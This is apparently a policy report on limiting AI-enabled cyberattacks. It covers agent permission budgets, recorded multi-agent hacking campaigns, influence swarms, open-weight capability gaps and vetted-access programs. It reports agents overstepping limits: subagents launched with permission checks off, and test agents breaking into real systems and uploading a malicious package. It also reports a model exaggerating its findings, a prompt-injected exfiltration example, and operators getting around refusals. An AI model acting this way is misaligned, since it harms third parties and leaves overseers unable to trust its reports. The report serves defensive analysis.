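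Power might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The repetition factor rises with each recent request. The closeness factor depends on three things that no agent may combine in one session: untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things outside. The factor is 1.5 for an agent that has one of these and 3 for an agent that has two. The system always refuses the third. After an agent's permission to read sensitive data expires, the system keeps a record that the agent has read it, because the data may still be in the agent's context.

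In the paper's example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 a minute. The agent receives a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private codebase a minute, and by the eighth it is using 49.3 units a minute, up from 3.5. It does not have enough units for a ninth, and about 18 minutes after the first request the budget runs out and it loses access to all eight. It never gets permission to publish them. When the agent does a legitimate task, repairing a faulty program, it uses 93 units and holds write access for only six minutes.

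Elastic least privilege comes closer than RATION to shrinking an agent's permissions as risk accumulates. RATION relaxes a threshold each time the agent reaches it, while elastic least privilege deducts more from the agent's budget for each further request and eventually revokes all the permissions it has borrowed. The scheme also makes subagents share their parent's budget and history of sensitive data, so an orchestrator gains nothing by spreading requests among them.

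Separate software grants and withdraws the agents' permissions, so the limits don't depend on the agents' cooperation. This matters because Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with permission checks switched off, apparently to complete the user's task.

RATION has much better evidence behind it. Parkinson and colleagues present only a short simulation with numbers they chose to illustrate the idea, and they don't know whether agents would respond to the prices. A budget also limits how long an agent holds a permission, which offers little protection if the agent can leak a file in seconds. Some legitimate work would become harder, such as moving private code into a public project, which combines all three forbidden things if the agent has also read untrusted content. The owner would have to approve an exception, and owners tend to say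 yes. The paper cites one company's finding that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests.

### What is left with open weights

Someone who runs an open-weights model on their own machines can leave out the classifiers, keep no records and start as many agents as the hardware allows. Product-only access is impossible once the model is public. RATION and elastic least privilege would still work technically, since both control an agent's actions from outside the model, and Du and colleagues found that RATION improved security with five different models. Honest operators of open models therefore have good reason to install such a system, but malicious operators would not install it.

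Only measures that someone else enforces still constrain a malicious operator. Whatever model an agent runs on, a bank can limit its transfers, a website can turn it away if it has no identifier, and a company can grant it permissions on the company's own systems for only minutes at a time. These limits work best against agents that have to request access, so they would do more against fraud through ordinary accounts than against an intruder who gets in by exploiting a flaw. Companies that rent out AI chips can also cap each customer's use, though this does little about models small enough to run at home.

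## Recorded incidents involving coordinated agents

An access rule can stop only attackers who depend on something the rule controls. In most recorded attacks by groups of agents, the operator used a free framework, and investigators often could not tell which model the agents ran on. The clearest case of attackers relying on one company's service is a 2025 espionage campaign, which the company ended by closing the attackers' accounts. Several break-ins in 2026 had no malicious operator, because AI companies were testing their own agents.

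### Espionage through a hosted service

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them and warned the organisations under attack. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the attacks with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

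The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Several instances of Claude, working together, did an estimated 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in. Anthropic did not publish the number of agents or the cost.

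Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* notes that the campaign was not fully autonomous. People also had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The security company ThreatDown regards such mistakes as a short-term obstacle. That seems right, since Anthropic thought the attack relied on abilities that models barely had a year earlier, and later attackers needed much less supervision.

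The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing authorised tests. A KYC check that asked for evidence of this might have stopped them, though a state-backed group could probably set up a real company to pass the check. Anthropic's monitoring stopped them, but only after some of the break-ins. Forrester argues that only AI vendors can see clearly how attackers use their models. If the group had run an open-weights model on its own machines, no vendor could have noticed.

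### One operator and 1,200 websites

About a year later, a criminal operator attacked 40 times as many targets. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign by searching the web for unprotected control panels of the Cairn framework. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) reports more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen of them, listing over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking person or group that wanted lasting access to online shops and their payment systems.

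Reuters identified the victims by examining the operator's Cairn activity. In a story carried by the Texas station KSEV Radio, it reported that the campaign began on September 25, 2026. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the operator had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost of each project, successful or not, at around $5.

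The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and software apparently fed new targets to the agents automatically. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. If failed attempts took as long, the operator must have run about 55 attacks at once to cover 1,200 sites in three weeks. Running ten at once, the campaign would have taken nearly four months.

Neither Fagerland nor Reuters gives the number of agents. In Cairn, agents working on the same site write their findings to a shared record, where the operator can also add hints. Each task is a separate project with its own record. So the agents coordinated within each attack, but the campaign became so large because the operator repeated the attack on many sites, which takes little coordination.

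The harm probably varied widely among the 100 companies. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached a standalone site containing only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The Israeli company Gambit Security documented a campaign in September that breached only 25 companies but stole at least 600,000 credit card records. A count of breached companies, like the one in the breach model, is a poor measure of damage on its own.

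The operator appeared to use both DeepSeek's model and Claude Code, but it is unclear what kind of account they had for either. Anthropic could have refused or suspended only the operator's use of Claude. DeepSeek could have closed an account on its hosted service, but it also publishes its model's weights, and the operator may have been running a copy.

It is unclear how much Claude contributed to the Cairn campaign, but an earlier attack, apparently carried out without Claude, allows a rough comparison. Its operator used a DeepSeek model with Hermes, a free framework. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises the case, which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reconstructed from May 2026. The agent went after about 460 targets, and Unit 42 confirmed 14 compromised systems. That is at most 3% of the targets, compared with about 8% in the Cairn campaign.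 The targets, dates and frameworks all differed, so this is weak evidence that Claude made the later attacks more successful. If it did, cutting off the operator's access to Claude would have reduced the number of breaches without ending the campaign.

In August 2026 Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. The owner of such a tool can check its customers and suspend them.

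### Forty-four agents and an unknown model

In October 2026 an unidentified operator used another free framework, CyberStrikeAI, to divide attacks among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes the findings of TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division. The platform automated every stage, from finding weaknesses to writing up the results. In a short period it tested whether suspected weaknesses were real at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", and the organisations were not necessarily breached. TrendAI does not know which model the agents used and gives no cost figure.

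ThreatBook discontinued the free version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), but this did little good because independent copies of the code are still available. Attackers also have alternatives. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes research by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky into hackers who used CyberStrikeAI and a similar tool called ARTEX.

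TrendAI also examined the servers of two attackers who relied less on AI. One spent 24 days in August and September on a campaign led by people, who used a language model to help plan it and build tools. This attacker also looked for other organisations' AI services, apparently to get a lot of computing cheaply. An identity check is little use against someone who takes over a legitimate customer's access, because the customer has already passed it. A spending cap or an alert to the customer would be more effective. The other attacker, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October, seems to have used AI only to write tools and scripts.

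Only the CyberStrikeAI operator left most of the work to agents, although news reports could easily describe all three operations as AI attacks. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) makes a similar point about a wave of data leaks from Japanese websites that many people blamed on AI. The company confirmed that AI had a part in some attacks on Japanese organisations, but found that the attackers still got in through old systems and poor settings. Fixing those would have protected the victims whichever model the attackers used, which supports the case for resilience.

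ARTEX did play a large part in some of these attacks. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a Japanese security company, reports in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) that it traced break-ins to a server that ran the tool and had been used to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The company then found six more servers used for AI attacks on Japanese businesses, each focused on a few industries, such as insurance and finance. The operators evidently chose their targets by country and industry, so companies in the same industry would have had good reason to warn each other.

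### Government accounts in Taiwan

The Israeli AI company Dream discovered a hacking campaign against Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Softprom's summary of Dream's findings describes up to eight subagents working in twelve waves, using the free frameworks Hermes and OpenClaw. Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed this. The cost is unknown.

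It is also unclear how much the hackers did themselves. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and agents, in a statement covered by Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry also said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). That is compatible with Dream's figures, since an agency can contain an attack after losing some records.

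TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* calls the attack "fully open source". Both frameworks were open, but they can run on hosted models. Softprom describes the operator getting around a model's refusals, which could happen with a hosted model or with an open one that still had its safeguards. Without knowing which model was used, nobody can tell whether a provider had a chance to stop the attack.

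Other campaigns have followed a similar pattern. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. In Latin America, two separate campaigns used agents against governments and financial firms. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* lists them among the first cases the company observed in which agents carried out an attack from break-in to data theft.

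### Which access rule could have stopped each attack

| Attack and operator | Agents | Targets and outcome | Human role | Access used | Access rule that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025: group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Several; number not published | About 30 organisations; a few breached | Chose targets and approved key steps | Accounts on a hosted service | Check of identity and purpose; earlier suspension |
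| Cairn, 2026: Chinese-speaking criminal or group | Unknown | Over 1,200 sites; more than 100 companies breached | Brief instructions | Open framework; apparently Claude Code and DeepSeek, type of account unknown | Account checks or caps for the Claude part; unknown for DeepSeek |
| CyberStrikeAI, 2026: unidentified | 44 | At least 19 organisations tested for weaknesses; breaches unknown | Platform automated the process | Open framework; model unknown | Unknown |
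| Taiwan, 2026: unidentified, from overseas | Up to 8 | 21 systems mapped, 85 accounts cracked, 2,500 records taken | Disputed | Open frameworks; model unknown | Unknown |

The cost is known only for the Cairn campaign. In the two cases marked unknown, access rules might still have worked. If CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents ran on a hosted model, the provider could have noticed their requests. If they ran on open weights, only a supplier of computing power or the targets could have hindered them.

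None of the four operators seems to have needed a provider's own multi-agent features. Three used free frameworks, and the espionage group built its own around Claude Code. Restricting features such as agent teams to verified customers would probably have changed little. Controlling access to the model, or limiting how much each account could use it, would have mattered more.

The last column lists rules that could have stopped an attack, though they might not have. An operator who lost access to Claude might have switched to another model and had less success, or opened another account.

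No attack in the table is known to have used a model reserved for verified users. This is consistent with access programs working, but it also means that models anyone could get were good enough to break into more than 100 companies. Restricting only the strongest models would not have prevented those break-ins.

### Influence operations

Agents could also pose as members of the public and spread propaganda. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes groups of agents that each keep a lasting identity and memory. The agents would pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adjust to how people respond, and work across several platforms with little human supervision.

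People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. If one operator runs a hundred seemingly unconnected accounts that express the same view in different words, readers may treat them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, which made them easier to recognise. Agents that remember past conversations could join a community and discuss its ordinary concerns for months before bringing up politics.

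The paper is mainly a warning about what such groups could do, and the operations observed so far have been more modest. In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for its clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator cared more about lasting engagement than about going viral, so the lack of a viral post does not prove that the operation failed, nor is it evidence that anyone changed their mind.

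The coordination in this case came from one model managing many accounts, rather than many agents planning together. The difference may not matter to people who read the posts, but it affects access policy, because a cap on simultaneous agents would not restrict a single agent that writes for 100 accounts in turn.

Access rules for the strongest models are probably less useful against propaganda than against hacking, because writing a political comment does not take a very capable model and, as with fraudulent emails, the text alone rarely reveals its purpose. Anthropic could connect the accounts to one customer because it hosted the model. If the operator had used open weights, the social media platforms would have had to infer this connection from the accounts' behaviour. Limiting how many accounts one person can run would work whichever model the operator used, although, like agent identifiers,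 it would make anonymity harder.

The harm is also harder to measure than the harm from hacking. A company can often establish that someone stole its records, but a voter who has read 20 comments from fake accounts can't easily tell whether the comments influenced them. Counts of accounts and posts measure an operation's effort. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not.

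### Accidents at AI companies

In 2026 several AI companies' own agents also broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's internal agents got into Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

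These were accidents, not misuse, because nobody at the companies wanted their agents to attack outsiders. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

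After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the operators were the companies' own staff. The accidents also weaken the assumption that a model is safe if only a few careful organisations have it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have some of the best-funded safety teams in the industry, and agents from all four caused break-ins within a few months.

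The breach model counts only breaches caused by malicious users, not accidental ones. It gives 48 expected breaches for an access program with 5,000 vetted users. If 1% of those users each caused one accidental break-in, that would add 50 breaches and roughly double the total. The 1% is only an illustration, and ordinary customers' agents can cause accidents too. But vetted users may each pose a larger risk of accidents, because they get stronger models with fewer safeguards and are more likely to use them for hacking tests.

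However, central control made it easier to respond. OpenAI could stop its most capable models because it held all the copies, but nobody could have paused every installation of Cairn. The disclosed accidents also affected far fewer organisations than the Cairn campaign did. This may be partly because the agents were running a few specific tests, while the Cairn operator kept supplying new targets.

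The accidents show how much outsiders depend on an AI company to disclose what its internal systems have done. A provider's monitoring can reveal a customer's misuse, but when the provider is the operator, it is monitoring itself. Outside evaluators with access to its records could reduce that dependence. The accidents are not evidence that AI companies would deliberately abuse their power, which is the main fear about concentrated control.

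### What case reports miss

All of these cases come from attacks that someone noticed. Fagerland found his because the operators had left their control panels open, and TrendAI's three cases also came from exposed servers. Fagerland concedes that better organised attackers probably would not leave their panels open. He saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, but state hackers are among those most likely to secure their panels. The known cases therefore over-represent careless operators, and skilled ones may use agents quite differently.

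Attacks are also easier to notice with some kinds of access than with others. Suppose providers detect half of the campaigns that use hosted models, and researchers detect one in 20 of those that use open weights. Five reported cases of each kind would then imply ten hosted campaigns and 100 with open weights. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the share of recorded attacks that used hosted models is a poor estimate of their share of all attacks.

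There have certainly been more attacks than detailed reports of them. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) covers an investigation of servers active since October, most of which hosted tools such as ARTEX. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to cyberattacks, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. There may be far fewer attackers than servers. The main Cairn operator had 14 control panels, and if every operator had as many servers, about 70 people or groups could account for all 1,000.

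Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a study for Unit 42, found that agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. Investigators may find more of these attacks as they learn to recognize the traces, so a rise in reported cases could come partly from better detection. Attackers may also learn to remove the traces, which would reduce the number of reported cases.

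Most of the reports come from companies that have a commercial interest in them. Dream, NorForge, Acronis and Trend Micro sell security products or services, so alarming findings can bring them customers. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, and its report on the espionage campaign also advertised its model's capabilities. These interests don't make the findings false. Trend Micro played down the role of AI in some attacks, and Taiwan's government confirmed the campaign that Dream had found. Claims that a victim or government has confirmed deserve more confidence than a company's unconfirmed figures.

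The success counts also need checking, because they can come from the agents' own records. In the espionage campaign, Claude's reports overstated what it had achieved. For the Cairn campaign, Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents to Reuters, and the engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating one at a supplier. The other companies listed as victims did not reply. The total of more than 100 victims is plausible because Reuters examined the operator's activity directly, but only a few companies have confirmed that they were victims.

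Case reports also cannot measure how many attacks a restriction prevented. When an attacker fails an identity check and gives up, there is no victim and usually no report. The same is true when a defender's agent finds a flaw and the owner fixes it before anyone exploits it. Providers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many accounts they refused or suspended for attempted attacks, how far each attack had got, and whether the same people later tried again with another model.

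## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Most operators in the recorded attacks used tools that anyone could get. A capability that only vetted users have today is likely to be available to anyone within about a year, so restricting access mainly delays its spread. The best-documented case is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. A rival company was selling a roughly comparable hosted model within the first month, and an open-weight model caught up after about seven months.

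### What the time is for

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments cannot indefinitely stop a dangerous capability from spreading and should prepare for its arrival. She distinguishes the frontier, which is what the best model can do at the moment, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A terrorist needs only the fixed capability, which more people can obtain as costs fall.

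She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the adaptation period an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to train the operators of power and water systems, help companies build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could also prepare for biological weapons by screening DNA orders, funding vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these measures as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Many of these measures involve no AI, so defenders can benefit from a warning even if they never get access to the restricted model.

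Toner favours short delays, such as keeping the newest models private for some months. She was answering a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, and she disagrees with them mostly about how long a restriction can last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adapting society, to complement controls on what AI systems can do.

A delay helps only if defenders know what is coming, can act, and finish before the capability spreads. Suppose the owners of vulnerable systems fix a tenth of those still vulnerable each month. The table shows the share they would have fixed by the time the capability reached attackers.

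| Delay | Owners start at once | Owners start three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5% | 0% |
| 4 months | 34% | 10% |
| 7 months | 52% | 34% |
| 12 months | 72% | 61% |

Owners who can fix only 2% a month would have fixed 13% after seven months, even if they started immediately. Hospitals may be in this position. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

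Testing provides some of the early warning. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the adaptation period for that capability had already begun.

Defenders finish only when a fix reaches users' machines, and publishing the fix can help attackers before then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw during the adaptation period and publishes a fix may therefore have much less time than that period to get it installed before attackers can exploit the flaw.

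### Measuring the gap between closed and open models

Researchers usually estimate the adaptation period by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If the best open model on May 1 matches the best closed model on January 1, the gap is four months. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

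From January to late May 2026, the gap averaged four months. Epoch AI's method counts an open model as having caught up when the scores are close. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model, released in June, had about the same general ability as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. At hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

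| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The organisations used different tests and models, so the October figure does not show that the gap widened after July. A separate study by Lyptus Research put the gap in hacking at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Despite their different methods, the estimates agree fairly well that open models follow within months.

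The gap also depends on how long the task is. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises but nearly seven months behind on attacks against a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model solved none of the challenges that required many connected steps in one set, though it often completed the early steps. If an agent stalls halfway through an attack, its average score greatly overstates its usefulness to a criminal.

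### Why the gap in misuse may differ

Public benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers may tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* found that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

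Poor hosting can cause the opposite error. Testers often run open models through outside companies, and the models will seem weaker than they are if those companies run them badly. The AI Security Institute also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

For misuse, safeguards may matter more than the capability gap between models. CAISI and the institute switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved developing a working attack, and anyone who runs an open model can remove whatever safeguards it has. An attacker may therefore get almost as much from an open model as from a safeguarded one that is six months ahead.

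The recorded attacks suggest that many attackers also don't need the best model. For attacks on small online shops, the adaptation period ended when an open model became good enough to carry them out, even if closed models have improved greatly since.

### Mythos-level hacking, April to November 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that defenders would have time to fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached malicious users.

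OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks when it released GPT-5.5 on April 23. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It also completed the institute's 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it three times. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead in developing attacks from known flaws, scoring 57% on CAISI's test compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

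GPT-5.5 went on sale with safeguards, as did Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Open models took longer:

| 2026 | Open-weight model | Evidence on its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2 | Similar to closed models from before Mythos Preview |
| July | Kimi K3 | Completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts |
| August | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months behind the closed frontier |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 |

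Kimi K3 still performed well below Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview. On a test with 41 known flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

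Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners during that time and then published it. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but according to the table of delays above, it protects only one system in twenty.

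Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5. In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June and is better at hacking, so the open model had probably caught up with the Preview too. The gap was therefore about seven months from Mythos Preview in April, or five from Mythos 5 in June.

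In the tests reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With only ten attempts, Kimi's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be considerably better. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, and the institute cautioned that the tests did not necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended one.

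Kimi refused none of the tasks. Fable 5.1's safeguards limit it to about the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, which scored 38% on the CAISI test, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. So since November, someone who fails an identity check may have been able to get more help from a downloaded copy of Kimi than from Fable 5.1, Anthropic's general product.

Anthropic's restriction caused only part of the seven-month delay. If the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April with Fable's safeguards, Moonshot would probably still have needed until autumn to build K3.1 Pro. The restriction kept a model of this class off general sale for about two months, and GPT-5.5 was available for most of that time. The partners' main advantage was that they could do security work that safeguards blocked for other customers.

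Closed models also kept improving. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. If the gap of four to seven months holds, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. Defenders can plan for this, but a forecast based on a few months of data could easily be wrong.

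### Theft, shared accounts and copying

A restriction would also end at once if someone stole the model's weights, even if no rival had built an equally good model. The theft might go unnoticed, and a government that carried it out would have good reason to keep it secret. Defenders might then go on preparing as if they had months left.

Access can also leak in a more ordinary way, when an employee of a vetted organisation lends someone a password or a criminal steals it. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking an account in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. The damage is easier to contain than after a theft of model weights, because the provider can close the account and read its records. Admitting more defenders protects more software, but it also gives the provider more accounts to watch.

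A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best outputs to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder thinks K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. Fable's classifiers block most hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would have had few hacking answers to learn from. But K3 could also have done poorly because Moonshot trained it less on hacking, so the results are weak evidence.

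If the accusation is true, selling a model publicly with safeguards can shorten the adaptation period by giving competitors material to copy, which would be a reason to keep some models internal for longer. But blocking hacking answers would have added little time here, since K3.1 Pro reached Mythos 5's level less than four months after K3's launch.

Falling costs widen access further once the weights are public. K3.1 Pro still needs a cluster of AI chips, but GLM-5.3 is about a ninth of its size. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a home computer could run a model at Mythos Preview's level by spring 2027. It may take longer, because small models could do well on general benchmarks and still fail at long attacks.

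Even a model that people already have can become more dangerous. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make public models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to adapt. More computing power has a similar effect. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million, the length of the hacking tasks it could complete rose from about 3 hours of human work to 10.5, according to The Decoder.

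### Have attackers kept pace with discovery?

Defenders who use their head start well should find flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Discovery has sped up. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

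At a steady 1.4% of a much larger total, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with roughly 700 or fewer from 2025. On this measure, attackers have kept pace with discovery. The steady share is somewhat surprising, because one might expect AI to find many obscure flaws in little-used software, which would lower it.

The count could be too low, since some flaws recorded in autumn will not have known victims until later. It also leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves, so defenders have had no warning of them. It is a poor measure of damage, because criminals can use one flaw against a single company or thousands.

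We also can't judge from the 1.4% whether restrictions worked. Attackers may leave most flaws alone because they already have enough ways in, including old systems that nobody has updated. In that case, a better model would hardly change the share, though it might let them attack more targets or strike sooner. The time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack would be a better measure of whether defenders still have long enough to install a fix. Comparing that time before and after November 5, when K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download, would give some idea of how much the end of the adaptation period harmed defenders.

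## Access programs that verify users

OpenAI and Anthropic both run access programs for cybersecurity to give defenders a head start. Members of Anthropic's program have found a very large number of software flaws. Outsiders can confirm fixes for far fewer of them, and the published counts don't show how many of the flaws members could have found with an ordinary model.

### Why give defenders more

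Developers deciding how widely to release a model that can hack tend to ask what harm it could do, and less often which defenders could use it safely. For example, if a model is very good at finding flaws in web servers, the company that maintains a popular server program could use it to protect thousands of sites with one update.

Giving such defenders more access than other users is usually called differential access. The researchers who coined the term in 2025 describe it in Lawfare as a strategy to tilt the balance towards defence. They think a developer should be more selective the more dangerous its model is. It should promote access to a model with modest abilities, perhaps by publishing it or paying for defenders to use it. It should manage access to a more dangerous model by verifying users and giving the most access to those with important work and good security. If a model could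 give a small gang the abilities of a government's hackers, the developer should deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. It could also keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

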